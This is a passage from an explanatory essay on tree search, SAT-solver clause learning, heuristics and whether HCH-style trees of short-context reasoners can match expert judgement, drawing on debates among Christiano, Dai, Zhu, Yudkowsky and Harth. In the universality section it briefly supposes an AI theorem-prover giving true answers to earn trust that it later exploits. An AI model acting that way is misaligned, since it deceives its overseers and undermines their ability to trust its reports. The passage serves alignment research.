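Suppose the solver first sets e and f to true, then sets several unrelated variables, and then sets a to true. Clause 1 forces b to be true, so clause 2 forces c to be true. Clause 3 forces d to be true. Then c, d and f are all true, which clause 4 forbids.

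DPLL would set a to false and continue. After changing one of the unrelated variables, it would try setting a to true again and run into the same contradiction. With ten unrelated variables in between, this could happen 1,024 times.

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which almost all modern solvers use, works backwards from the contradiction to find its cause. Clauses 2 and 4 together imply that b, d, e and f are not all true. Clause 1 made b true because a was true, and clause 3 made d true because a and e were true. So a, e and f cannot all be true. The solver adds this as a new clause, and from then on it sets a to false whenever e and f are true. It also goes straight back to the point where it chose e and f, because the unrelated variables didn't contribute to the contradiction.

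### Proofs that reuse their steps

Computer scientists have proved how much work this reuse can save. The step that combines two clauses into a new one, as in the example, is called resolution. It takes one clause containing a variable and another containing its opposite, removes that variable from both, and joins what is left. A series of these steps that ends in a clause with no conditions, which nothing can satisfy, proves that the original list has no solution. A general proof can use any clause as often as needed, but a tree-like proof can use each derived clause only once and has to derive it again for a second use.

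*Near Optimal Separation of Tree-Like and General Resolution* (Ben-Sasson, Impagliazzo and Wigderson, 2004) shows that for any list of clauses with no solution, the smallest tree-like proof is exactly the size of the smallest branching search that finds a violated clause for every assignment. A tree of isolated nodes that branch on one variable at a time therefore needs at least as many nodes as the shortest tree-like proof has steps.

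They then constructed lists of clauses for which the two types of proof differ enormously in length. Each list describes a network of n points, where some are starting points and each of the others has two earlier points as inputs. Every point has two variables. The clauses require that each starting point has at least one true variable, that a point has at least one true variable if both its inputs do, and that the final point has none. These requirements contradict each other. A general proof goes through the points in order and derives for each one that at least one of its variables is true. This takes a fixed number of steps per point, so the proof's length is proportional to n. No clause in the proof has more than six conditions, so even a node with a very short context could carry out any step.

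If two later points in a tree-like proof need the same earlier point, the proof has to derive that point twice, together with everything leading up to it. Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved that the size of the smallest tree-like proof is exponential in the network's pebbling number, P, which is the smallest number of values a computer must hold in memory at once to work through the network while reusing results. For some networks, P is proportional to n / log n.

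The argument by Ben-Sasson and colleagues uses a game between two players, the Prover and the Delayer. The Prover names a variable. The Delayer either sets it or scores a point and lets the Prover set it. The game ends when some clause is violated. If there is a tree-like proof with S steps, the Prover can follow it from the root, moving into the smaller of the two branches whenever the Delayer scores. Each point at least halves the remaining tree, so the Delayer can score at most log₂ S points. But on these clauses, they found a way for the Delayer to always score at least P − 3 points, so S is at least 2^(P−3).

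The gap cannot be much larger, because any general proof with S steps has a tree-like version with at most exp(O(S log log S / log S)) steps.

The lower bound holds for every rule for choosing the next variable, so a tree that shares nothing cannot beat it even by choosing variables in the best order. The bound is for formulas that have no solution. When a formula has one, a lucky searcher can go straight to it, but a searcher that makes a wrong choice enters a branch without a solution, and proving that before leaving takes the same amount of work.

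### What a tree of nodes would need

Part of clause learning works in a tree without a shared table, because it needs only the replies that a node gets from its children. A child that finds no solution can also return the reason, such as "no solution, because e and f are true". If the reason does not mention the variable that the parent has just set, the other value will fail too, and the parent can report the failure upwards without trying it. The proof is still tree-like because distant branches cannot use the reason, so the exponential lower bound still applies.

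To save repeated work, nodes need a store of lessons that all the branches can use. Ought had a reason to avoid a shared store that nodes could change, because each worker's job was to return whatever was most helpful to the node that asked, and that job is less clear if one worker's changes can affect distant parts of the tree. Instead, a parent can give its first child a pointer to the store, get back a pointer to a longer version, and pass that to the second child. All the information then travels through questions and answers. But the second child has to wait for the first, so the tree loses the speed of searching both branches at once.

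The other problem is choosing which lessons to read, which is difficult even for ordinary computers. According to Ginsberg, solvers spend most of their time working out consequences, and that time can grow in proportion to the number of stored clauses, which can grow exponentially. A solver called TiniSat kept every clause and nearly stopped making progress on difficult problems, so practical solvers delete some. In theory, they lose a guarantee by doing so, because researchers showed that clause learning with occasional restarts of the search is as powerful as general resolution only for solvers that keep what they learn.

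A node can hold far fewer clauses than a solver can. It can easily tell whether a clause applies, because the clause about a, e and f matters only to a node whose partial candidate sets some of those variables. A node could divide the store among its children, with each reading a small part and returning the relevant clauses, but doing this for every question would multiply the total work. Indexing the clauses by variable would take less work. A lesson from a less formal search, such as "this approach to the proof fails because the bound is too weak", is much harder to index, because deciding whether it applies elsewhere takes some understanding of both branches.

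### How parallel SAT solvers share

Designers of parallel SAT solvers face a version of this problem, though their workers have gigabytes of memory. In a *Practical SAT Solving* lecture, Iser and Schreiber (2025) compared the task to managing antisocial puzzle experts who work best when left undisturbed. There are two main approaches. In cube-and-conquer, a program splits the problem by setting some variables in advance, and each worker solves one part alone. In clause sharing, every worker searches the entire problem and sends the others clauses it learns.

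Cube-and-conquer has solved some famous mathematical problems, but its performance depends heavily on how the problem is split. In *Problem Partitioning via Proof Prefixes*, Battleman, Reeves and Heule (2025) warn that a bad split can leave each part as hard as the original, and the total computing time can then grow exponentially. In one of their tests, a single core solved a formula in 2,162 seconds. After they split it with their own tool, Proofix, the parts took 16,375 seconds of computing in total, and 32 cores working together needed 2,252 seconds. Two other splitting methods increased the total more than eightfold. However, Proofix reduced the total on five of the eight formulas in the same comparison.

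Proofix uses failed search to choose its splits. It runs an ordinary solver until the solver has learned about 100,000 clauses, counts how often each variable appears in them, and splits on the most frequent one. Battleman and colleagues tested it on formulas without solutions from the SAT Competition that had taken a single solver more than 1,000 seconds. For 63% of these formulas, splitting the formula into 1,024 parts and solving them on 32 cores was faster than using the single solver, even counting the time spent choosing the split.

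MallobSat, described in *Streamlining Distributed SAT Solver Design* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and Biere, 2025), is the leading example of clause sharing. Its workers regularly pool their newest clauses and pass on the shortest. When one worker learns a clause, the others no longer need to explore the area it rules out. Sharing works even if all the workers start out identical, because they receive slightly different clauses at slightly different times and soon diverge.

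A simple way to choose which lessons to read is to prefer short clauses. A clause with three conditions rules out an eighth of all assignments, while one with 20 rules out about one in a million, so the clauses that take up the least room also tend to save the most work.

Sharing also requires workers to describe the problem in the same terms. Many solvers simplify the formula while they search, for example by eliminating variables, and a worker cannot use a clause about a variable it has eliminated. In one run on 768 cores, about 22% of the workers could use less than half of the clauses they received. Schreiber and colleagues switched off these simplifications and had a single core simplify the formula once for all workers. Nodes in a tree could similarly fail to use each other's results if they rephrase their questions in their own words.

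Adding cores gives large speedups, but they are far from proportional to the number of cores. With the new design, going from 48 to 3,072 cores raised the number of formulas solved within 300 seconds from 294 to 334 out of 400, and raised the total speedup over one core from 20 to 111.5. On formulas that took a single core at least an hour, 3,072 cores were 315 times as fast as one, about 10% of the ideal speedup.

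In the 2026 SAT Competition, the best single-core solver solved 276 formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the news page of Schreiber's research group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The group's solver solved 300 with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. The 800-core machine could use five times as much computing per formula as the 32-core one, and the main benefit was speed.

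### Formulas that defeat resolution

Sharing cannot always remove the exponential cost, because some formulas have no short resolution proof. The best-known example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes if each hole holds only one. The formula's clauses require that every pigeon has a hole and that no two pigeons share one. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of every resolution proof that these clauses contradict each other grows exponentially with n, however often the proof reuses its steps. Other researchers later proved similar results for more families of formulas, including randomly generated ones. These theorems concern only resolution proofs, so the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026, which refuted the exponential time hypothesis, do not affect them.

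A person can solve the pigeonhole problem immediately by counting, but resolution has no quick way to count. In tests by Schreiber and colleagues, an older version of MallobSat that mixed several types of solver took under a second to solve each of 17 formulas that were difficult or impossible for the new design's uniform workers. The 17 included two pigeonhole problems and eleven colouring problems. Lingeling, an older solver that can reason directly about how many of a group of variables are true, solved all of them. The team's entry for the 2026 SAT Competition therefore runs Lingeling alongside the main search, in case a formula can be solved by counting (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026, *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*).

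## How much judgement saves, and what it misses

Besides avoiding repeated work through caching and clause learning, a tree can use good judgement to skip some work entirely. A heuristic takes a partial candidate, such as 01, and estimates how promising it is, for example the chance that a solution begins with it. The tree can then explore the promising branches first or skip the others. *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (Guid, 2010) describes heuristics as representing the solver's knowledge of the subject. Human experts usually have much richer knowledge than computers, which make up for it by searching faster.

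A four-wheel bicycle lock has 10,000 combinations. On a badly made lock, each wheel catches slightly at the right digit, so a thief can set the wheels one at a time and needs at most 40 tries. On a well-made lock, the thief learns nothing until all four digits are right. Most search problems fall somewhere between the two.

### Ordering and cutting

If a tree uses a heuristic only to order its branches, a bad estimate slows the search, but the tree will still try every candidate if it runs long enough. If the tree cuts branches with low estimates, a bad estimate can permanently exclude the solution. McCreesh and Prosser's slides *Value-Ordering and Discrepancies* use the phrase "yes means yes, no means maybe" for searches that leave out branches.

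Some cuts are safe because they don't rely on an estimate. Suppose the target is 22 and a node has already taken 9 and 15. Its total is 24, and adding more numbers can only make it larger, so the node can stop. A node can also stop if adding all the remaining numbers to its total would not reach the target.

The effective branching factor, the average number of branches a tree follows at each level, measures how much the tree saves in total. In a 60-digit search, a factor of 2 gives about 10¹⁸ paths, 1.2 gives about 56,000, and 1.1 gives about 300. A tree has a factor of 1.2 if it follows both branches at about 16 of the 60 levels and only one at the rest. The growth is still exponential, and at 120 digits a factor of 1.2 gives about 3 billion paths. To avoid exponential growth, the number of levels where the heuristic is unsure has to stay almost constant as the answer gets longer.

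The search also has to keep the right branch at every level when it cuts others. If the right branch survives each level with probability 0.98, independently of the other levels, a 60-digit search succeeds 30% of the time. With probability 0.95, it succeeds less than 5% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, the chance of losing the right branch at each level can be at most about 1 in 570.

### Recovering from wrong turns

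A search that follows only the heuristic's first choice at each level will usually fail in a deep tree, but it may have gone wrong at only one or two levels. *Limited Discrepancy Search* (Harvey and Ginsberg, 1995) proposes trying the heuristic's path first, then every path that departs from it once, then twice, and so on. The search eventually tries every path, so it will find a solution if one exists.

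A 60-digit search has 1,831 paths with at most two departures from the heuristic's choices. If there is one solution and the heuristic picks the right branch 98% of the time, one of these paths reaches it 88% of the time. At 95% accuracy, the search has to allow up to four departures, or about 524,000 paths, to succeed 82% of the time.

Harvey and Ginsberg worked out an example with 30 levels, about a billion leaves and a little over a million solutions. A search that picks paths at random must visit 39,000 nodes for an 80% chance of finding a solution. With a heuristic that is right at 95% of the choices, their method needs 990. Ordinary backtracking does little better than following the heuristic once, because it revises its latest choices first and so, after a mistake near the top, spends all its time in a region with no solutions.

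Heuristics tend to be least reliable at the top of the tree. Harvey and Ginsberg observed this for many problems, and *Depth-Bounded Discrepancy Search* (Walsh, 1997) describes a search that therefore explores more alternatives to the early choices. In a tree of nodes, the root has to judge partial candidates of one digit, which give it very little information about the whole answer.

### Measuring knowledge in bits

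Knowing one binary digit of the answer for certain halves the number of candidates. Any other yes-or-no fact that rules out half the remaining candidates helps as much, so twenty such facts reduce a search over 60 binary digits to about a trillion candidates. Real heuristics are less certain, but the information they provide can also be measured in binary digits.

Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, analysed a heuristic that divides probability among the children of each partial candidate. The probability π of a partial candidate is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. Their method, Levin tree search, always expands the partial candidate with the lowest ratio of depth to π. They proved that it reaches a solution of depth d and probability π after at most d/π expansions.

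To prove the bound, let c be the solution's cost, which is its depth d divided by its probability π. When the search reaches the solution, every leaf of the explored tree has a cost of at most c, so its depth is at most c times its probability. The path to each leaf, including the leaf, has at most as many nodes as the leaf's depth, so the tree has at most as many nodes as the sum of its leaves' depths. The leaves' probabilities add up to at most 1, so that sum is at most c.

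Doubling the probability that the heuristic gives to the solution therefore halves the bound. A heuristic with no information gives every 60-digit string a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, so it is missing all 60 bits. A heuristic that gives its first choice a probability of 0.95, and is right that often, is typically right at 57 levels of a 60-digit search and wrong at three. It gives the solution a probability of 0.95⁵⁷ × 0.05³, or about 1 in 149,000, so it is missing about 17 bits. It has supplied the other 43, and Levin tree search needs at most about 9 million expansions. If the search instead followed only the heuristic's first choice, it would visit just 60 nodes but fail 95% of the time.

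The 17 missing bits correspond to an effective branching factor of about 1.22. If the heuristic is right 98% of the time, the factor is about 1.10. The factor of 1.2 above requires a heuristic that gets about 95% of successive digits right, and the factor of 1.1 requires about 98%.

A heuristic also has to be well calibrated. If it gives the right branch a probability of 0.001, that one mistake adds about ten bits to the difficulty of the search. Cutting the branch gives it a probability of zero, so the search can never find the solution.

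Orseau and colleagues tested their methods on 1,000 computer-generated levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, using probabilities from a neural network. The results were competitive with those of a leading planning program. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the same method to partial lines of reasoning written by a language model.

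### When wrong branches look wrong

The calculations so far assume that a search gets no sign of a wrong turn until it reaches a leaf. A heuristic that also recognises dead ends can do far better. *Searching a Tree with Permanently Noisy Advice* (Boczkowski, Korman and Rodeh, 2016) studies a tree in which every node points to one of its neighbours. A sound pointer leads one step closer to the solution, so in a wrong branch it leads back up. With probability q a node is faulty and points to a random neighbour. The advice is permanent, so querying a node again gives the same pointer.

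If each node has Δ neighbours, the difficulty changes sharply when q is around 1/√Δ. Below that threshold, one algorithm finds a solution at depth d in a number of moves proportional to d√Δ. Above it, every algorithm needs a number of moves that grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

The threshold comes from counting the wrong leaves that look better than the right one. In a tree of depth D, about Δ^D leaves have a path to the solution that goes through the root. Each path has about 2D nodes, and the advice along it can make the wrong leaf look better if nearly all of those nodes are faulty, which happens with probability about q^(2D). The expected number of wrong leaves that look better is therefore about (q²Δ)^D, which grows with depth if q²Δ exceeds 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With 100 neighbours per node, a search is easy if one node in 25 is faulty and exponentially hard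 if one in five is.

Splitting a question into more branches therefore requires more accurate nodes. The model also assumes that faults are independent, which is optimistic. A reasoner that misjudges a partial candidate will probably misjudge many of its extensions for the same reason, and consulting an identical copy won't help much.

### Perfect judgement in games

In chess, we can calculate exactly how much work good ordering can save. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees a draw and is considering another. Once it finds a winning reply for the opponent, it can reject the second move without looking at the other replies. This is called alpha-beta pruning, and it always gives the same result as a full search. The program skips all the other replies if it looks at the winning one first, but none if it looks at it last.

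With b moves in every position and a search d moves deep, counting each player's moves separately, a full search examines bᵈ final positions. Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, showed that with perfect ordering, the number is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. Chess has about 35 moves per position. For a search eight moves deep, that means about 2.25 × 10¹² final positions without pruning and 3,001,249 with perfect ordering.

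To show that a position is worth at least a draw, a player needs one good move at each of their own turns but has to answer every possible move by the opponent. The proof therefore branches 35 ways at only four of the eight levels, which halves the exponent. A second proof of the same size shows that the position is worth no more than a draw, and the two proofs share one final position.

Real programs came close to this limit decades ago. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, measured strong programs for chess, checkers and Othello. In positions that the programs had searched deeply, where one good move was enough to stop the search, the first move they tried was good enough more than 90% of the time. Much of this judgement came from search itself, because each program first searched to a shallower depth and remembered the best moves it found. Earlier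 reports put four chess programs at between 1.2 and 2.2 times the smallest possible search. (AlphaZero later learned its judgement of moves by playing against itself.)

Even with perfect ordering, the cost is exponential, with an effective branching factor of √35, or about 5.9. Searching nine moves deep instead of eight multiplies the number of final positions by 18. Plaat and colleagues pointed out that ordering has no effect in positions where no move stops the search, because the program has to examine every move.

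### Showing that nothing is there

If a search problem has no solution, every position in its tree is like those chess positions. Both branches of every node have to fail, so their order makes no difference. Smith and Sturdy state this in *Value Ordering for Finding All Solutions* for searches that backtrack one step at a time and branch once for each value of a variable. They also found that the order can matter if the search rules out a value it has just tried and works out the consequences before trying the next one.

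Limited discrepancy search does extra work in this case, because each round repeats paths from earlier ones. The heuristic can save time on these problems only by choosing a better question to branch on.

No selection from 4, 7, 9 and 15 adds up to 21. If the tree decides on the numbers in that order, and stops a branch when its total is too high or the remaining numbers can't reach the target, it visits 27 of the 31 possible nodes. If it decides on 15 first, then 9, then 7, it visits only seven. The other numbers add up to 20, so the first step rules out every selection without 15, which is half the tree. Both counts stay the same whether the tree first tries taking a number or leaving it out.

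### What heuristics do for SAT solvers

Most modern SAT solvers choose which variable to branch on with a heuristic called VSIDS. The solver keeps a score for each variable, raises it whenever the variable is involved in a contradiction, and lets old scores fade. It branches on the variable with the highest score, so it keeps working on the part of the problem where it has recently failed. *Understanding VSIDS Branching Heuristics in Conflict-Driven Clause-Learning SAT Solvers* (2015) found that VSIDS focuses the search on groups of closely related variables far more than random choices do.

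In *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers*, Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva (2011) measured how much the choice of heuristic matters. They took 1,000 formulas from practical applications, shuffled each in ten ways, and gave the solver MiniSAT 1,000 seconds for each version. They compared VSIDS with random choices and with DLIS, an older heuristic that picks the entry appearing most often in clauses not yet satisfied. MiniSAT learned clauses in all three cases.

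| Type of formula | Runs | Solved with VSIDS | Solved with DLIS | Solved with random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit testing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hardware verification | 2,000 | 1,984 | 1,700 | 1,949 |
| Product configuration | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| Software verification | 1,200 | 1,006 | 592 | 302 |
| Cryptanalysis | 300 | 237 | 22 | 35 |
| All twelve types | 10,000 | 9,068 | 6,932 | 7,325 |

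Good judgement made no difference for circuit testing, but for cryptanalysis it made the difference between solving most of the formulas and solving few. DLIS, a sensible-looking heuristic, did worse overall than random choices. This may be partly because it is slow, since it has to update its counts every time the solver sets or unsets a variable. However, it solved 477 formulas that random choices could not. Judgement mattered less than learning from failure, since MiniSAT with VSIDS but without clause learning solved only 4,837 formulas.

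Samar, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) showed in *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* that clause learning with a version of VSIDS takes polynomial time on a family of formulas for which plain branching search needs exponential time. Each formula encodes the false claim that some finite ordered list has no smallest element.

By contrast, Vinyals (2020), in *Hard Examples for Common Variable Decision Heuristics*, built formulas that have short proofs but take exponential time with several common heuristics that favour recently conflicting variables. Each formula has an easy part, which alone is enough to prove that there is no solution, and a hard part. Branching on the easy variables quickly leads to a contradiction that involves the hard ones, so the heuristic raises the hard variables' scores and the solver gets stuck in the hard part. A solver that uses a suitable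 fixed order solves these formulas easily, and for some settings making many choices at random also works better than the heuristic. Vinyals also cites a more general result by Atserias and Müller (2019) that, if P and NP are different, no deterministic solver that produces resolution proofs can always efficiently find one close to the shortest.

### When partial answers carry no signal

Some problems give a heuristic no information about which branch to try first. A cryptographic hash function is a program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. Suppose the task is to find a 60-digit input that produces a given output. A candidate with 59 correct digits produces an output that looks no closer to the target than any other candidate's. A node that receives a partial candidate can't tell whether the digits are right, even though it can read every line of the program.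 Its best estimate is therefore a probability of one half for each branch. Orseau and colleagues calculate that Levin tree search then expands about 2^(d+1) nodes to reach a solution at depth d, which is about as many as the full digit tree contains.

A function that scrambles its input poorly can leave a signal that a search can use. For example, the cryptanalysis formulas in Katebi and colleagues' tests came from attacks on hash functions, and VSIDS solved most of them.

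A problem's size is a poor guide to whether it has a signal. According to slides by Elffers, Giráldez Cru and colleagues (2018), *Seeking Practical CDCL Insights from Theoretical SAT Benchmarks*, the largest formula that any solver settled in the 2017 SAT Competition had 8,905,808 variables, and proving it had no solution took about 69 minutes. The smallest formula that no solver settled within 5,000 seconds had 222 variables.

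A problem can also have a signal that isn't visible in any small part of it. Removing any single clause from the pigeonhole formula lets the remaining clauses all be true together, so a node that reads only a few clauses has no reason to suspect a contradiction.

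## Whether short-context reasoners can supply the judgement

A heuristic that picks the right branch 95% of the time can cut a 60-digit search from about 10¹⁸ paths to a number an ordinary computer can handle. If a tree of people does the search, the judgement about which branch to pick has to come from people who each see only a short question. Whether they can supply it depends on what kind of knowledge it needs.

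A mathematician looking for a proof uses background knowledge, such as theorems, standard methods and ordinary language. They also use intuition, such as a feeling they can't explain that an approach will fail, and insight into the particular problem, built up over months of failed attempts. If every node in a tree is a copy of the mathematician from before they started on the problem, every node has the background knowledge and the intuition, but it can apply them only to what it reads, and it lacks the insight gained from those months of work.

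### What a narrow question leaves out

A node that can read for a day can use most of its background knowledge. But under the much tighter limits that Christiano considered for security, a question would hold only 10 to 38 words. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that such a limit also keeps people from using much of what they know. Dai compared this knowledge to the connections in a large neural network, which are useful only when the network gets the kind of input it was trained on. Translators know a lot about tone and idiom that they recall only when they read a whole sentence in context. If a tree splits the sentence into phrases and sends each to a different node, no node reads enough to recall that knowledge.

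Christiano knew this and proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway. In a passage that Dai quotes, he calls the result an "impoverished overseer", which can answer only about a billion of the most common questions. In a search, each bit of information about the answer that the nodes lose this way can double the work.

Dai thought the nodes would lose understanding of language and people as well as skill. To divide a request into subquestions, a node has to understand what the user meant, and sentences often have several meanings that a reader with a shallow grasp of the language would miss. A node also has to judge what the user would want, which relies on a sense of other people that nobody can fully write down. Dai expected a tree of such nodes to take requests too literally.

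Christiano answered that the tree could recover the knowledge from outside, by studying texts and recordings or by asking people, and store it so that no single node has to read it all at once. Dai objected that if the nodes contribute little beyond following literal instructions, it isn't clear why a tree is better than ordinary machine learning. Dai also argued that learning from people brings back the original dilemma, because long exchanges risk corrupting the person teaching the tree, and short ones don't convey what that person knows.

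In the discussion below Dai's post, Saunders was unsure whether any limit on what nodes read would leave the tree both safe enough and competent enough.

### Intuitions that nobody can explain

Dai had raised a related objection in a 2018 comment to Christiano. After someone has thought about a problem for hours or years, a solution sometimes comes to mind with no apparent source. Dai guessed that the person's mind builds and tests ways of thinking about the problem and uses them to guide a search. People can't observe this process in themselves, so they can't write subquestions that would reproduce it.

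This objection doesn't affect every use of intuition. A node that can read the whole problem and a partial candidate can estimate that the candidate is about 90% likely to work without explaining why, and a search needs nothing more from a heuristic. But when the problem is too long for one node, several nodes have to put the judgement together from pieces, which requires someone to know what the pieces are.

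Saunders replied that, as he understood the plan, the tree would use whatever search heuristics people can put into words and would accept somewhat worse solutions. Christiano defended the plan by saying that he only wanted to compete with a particular set of AI training techniques, and that learning skills by imitating people raised different kinds of problems. Dai thought this goal was too narrow, because developers who didn't care about safety could use the other techniques. The discussion then turned to whether training could supply the missing heuristics, with a search for binary strings as the test case.

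### Ramanujan's street

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu doubted that spelling out each step of reasoning in words could reproduce the intuitions of Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for results that seemed to come from nowhere. Zhu quoted a well-known story in which Ramanujan was given a puzzle. The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right. The puzzle is to find n and x. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that gave the solution for every possible street. He said he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem.

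A commenter replied that this isn't so mysterious. The sum to the left of house x is x(x − 1)/2, and the sum to its right is n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting these equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2. If p = 2n + 1 and q = 2x, this becomes

p² − 2q² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, which is usually solved with the continued fraction for √2. The fraction gives the solutions p/q = 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on. The solution 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only answer in the range. The commenter thought that an experienced mathematician could see the link to Pell's equation within a minute and then think of continued fractions almost at once. A node with 15 minutes and the right training could therefore solve the puzzle using background knowledge.

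Ramanujan left nearly 3,900 results, though, and one puzzle does not explain them all. The same commenter cited Bruce Berndt, a mathematician who spent decades proving the theorems in Ramanujan's notebooks. Berndt believed that nothing simply came to Ramanujan and that he had worked out every step. When a colleague arrived in taxi number 1729, Ramanujan told him that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³), a fact Ramanujan had already written in a notebook.

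If Berndt is right, the results did not come from an ability that no one could put into words, which helps the case for HCH. But they came from one person working for years on connected problems, and short-context nodes can't do that either.

Zhu conceded that reasoning in explicit steps is enough to check Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have proved most of them. But checking is already easy in a search problem, and a tree that can confirm a given formula may still have to try exponentially many formulas to find it.

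### Universality

The question in Zhu's title uses a term from Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). Christiano asked whether a large enough team of humans can follow any kind of reasoning that works. He compared a question-answering system A, such as HCH, with another computation C, such as a chess program. A's beliefs are the answers it gives. An observer has to infer C's beliefs from its behaviour, and might conclude from a chess program's moves that it values a pawn at three moves' worth of time.

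To define "better informed", Christiano used the observer's own beliefs. Write 𝔼 for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for A's and 𝔼² for C's. A dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the beliefs of A and C,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

An observer's estimate of X is always the estimate they expect A to give, whatever they learn about A's and C's beliefs. Suppose A puts the chance that a solution starts with 0 at 30%, and C puts it at 80%. An observer who learns both figures still estimates 30%, because A's estimate already takes into account anything useful in C's.

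No fixed system can dominate every computation, so A has to grow with C. A is universal if, for every C, a version of A only slightly more powerful than C dominates it. In a reply to a comment, Christiano said he was aiming for a tree with a budget of kn to dominate a tree with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. Elsewhere he assumed that HCH with a budget of kn dominates any computation that HCH could simulate with a budget of n. If this were true and k were small, no program could predict where a solution lies much better than a tree with a few times the budget needed to simulate that program.

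Christiano worked through examples of how a tree might understand a program that predicts well. Suppose the program makes deductions from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". HCH can follow the deductions, see that the rules explain past data well, and conclude that they are probably true. It can then use the rules to reach the same conclusions as the program. If the program simulates a room atom by atom, HCH also has to work out which atoms make up Bob. Christiano was most worried about programs whose methods work but have no clear explanation. Even when an explanation exists, it may be much longer than the program and much harder to find.

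Dai doubted that a constant k would be enough. To dominate a program that reasoned like Ramanujan, the tree might have to take the program apart, discover why it works and develop new theory to explain it. Dai thought the computation this takes could easily grow faster than linearly with the program's size, and perhaps faster than any polynomial.

Christiano replied that a universal reasoner may use an intuition simply "because it works". If the tree checked a theorem-prover's past claims and found them true, it could trust the next one. It needs to understand more only if the same intuitions imply things that nobody can check, or if the prover might be giving true answers to earn trust that it will later exploit. For a search, a good track record is enough because the checker will reject wrong answers, but the tree then relies on a heuristic that something else discovered.

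One of Christiano's candidate systems shows how much computation that discovery can take. One tree scores pieces of advice by how much they would help with a question, a perfect optimiser finds the highest-scoring piece, and a second tree uses it to answer. The advice can be about as long as the description of C. If no one knows how to look for good advice, finding the best 60-bit piece means scoring 2⁶⁰ of them, which is the original problem again. Christiano wanted to know first whether such systems would be universal with perfect optimisation, and only then whether trained models could optimise well enough. He did not think any of his practical versions was plausibly universal without some further mechanism.

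Christiano also noted that narrow inputs conflict with his definition of universality. If the observer knows something that a person can recall only when reading a long input, a tree of people who read only short inputs lacks that knowledge and cannot dominate the observer. The tree might still be universal from the point of view of someone who knows less. Dai objected that Christiano had given no reason to trust a less informed point of view. Christiano replied that this was like being told that anyone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to behave well. He thought that should be fairly reassuring, even though the AI might cause an accident that a chemist would have foreseen.

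### Ideas that take longer than a node's life

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put a harder case to Christiano in 2018. He asked how a tree of clever people could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each person started out knowing only arithmetic and lived for one day, which is long enough to learn algebra. Hessian-free optimisation trains neural networks using information about how the error curves, without writing out the enormous table of second derivatives that describes the curve. Yudkowsky chose it because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for someone to use it in a design. People can grasp a second derivative as acceleration, but he thought that engineers need real calculus to understand this method.

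With pointers, a tree of these people can run any program, including one that does the inventing. Yudkowsky ruled that out because people who carry out the steps of a program they don't understand are like a dog trained to operate a Turing machine, and their good intentions have no effect on what the program does. This matters for Christiano's purposes because he wanted the people to steer the tree.

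Christiano expected that even people with only a short time each would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He thought amplification could do things that seemed harder to him than inventing the method. He agreed that amplification can't do better than letting one person think for as long as they like. The two disagreed about how far people can divide up thinking, and Christiano hoped to settle this with experiments on simple tasks.

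In a 2021 post, Rafael Harth tried to identify what a tree of nodes that each live for an hour loses compared with one person who thinks for a hundred years. Both divide problems into subquestions. For example, someone who multiplies 12 by 17 in their head will probably think of 10 × 17 first, then 2 × 17. The difference is that the long-lived person can switch between asking and answering millions of times, while a node can do so only a few times.

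Harth modelled progress on a question as a number, y, that has to reach the question's difficulty. He thought each answer to a subquestion was more likely to add a share c of the understanding already reached than to cover a fixed share of the difficulty, because people ask better questions once they understand a problem. After t subquestions, understanding would then have grown by a factor of (1 + c)ᵗ. He rejected the fixed share because it would let a node solve any question with the same number of subquestions, whereas one good subquestion almost solves a textbook exercise on complex numbers but makes hardly any progress on Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes).

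With c = 0.5, for example, a node that can ask ten questions multiplies its understanding by about 58. A long-lived thinker who gets only a thousandth as much from each question reaches the same multiple after about 8,100 questions. At ten seconds per question, this takes less than a day, leaving the thinker almost a hundred years.

A node could ask its children which subquestions to ask. Harth thought this would not help much, because choosing the right questions is about as hard as solving the problem, and people learn which questions are right by trying the wrong ones first. He also worried that nodes have to put everything they pass on into words. Words can't convey a skill that takes many examples to learn, and a child may leave out the most important thing it found because it doesn't know what the larger problem is. Strong HCH, in which a parent can go back to the same child, helps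 with the missing context but not with the other problems.

Harth said his model is only a rough picture, and it assumes that each node starts with no understanding. If people can write down what they have understood, a parent can pass it on and the next node can continue from there. Experiments can test whether notes can carry that much.

### Judging which branch deserves more work

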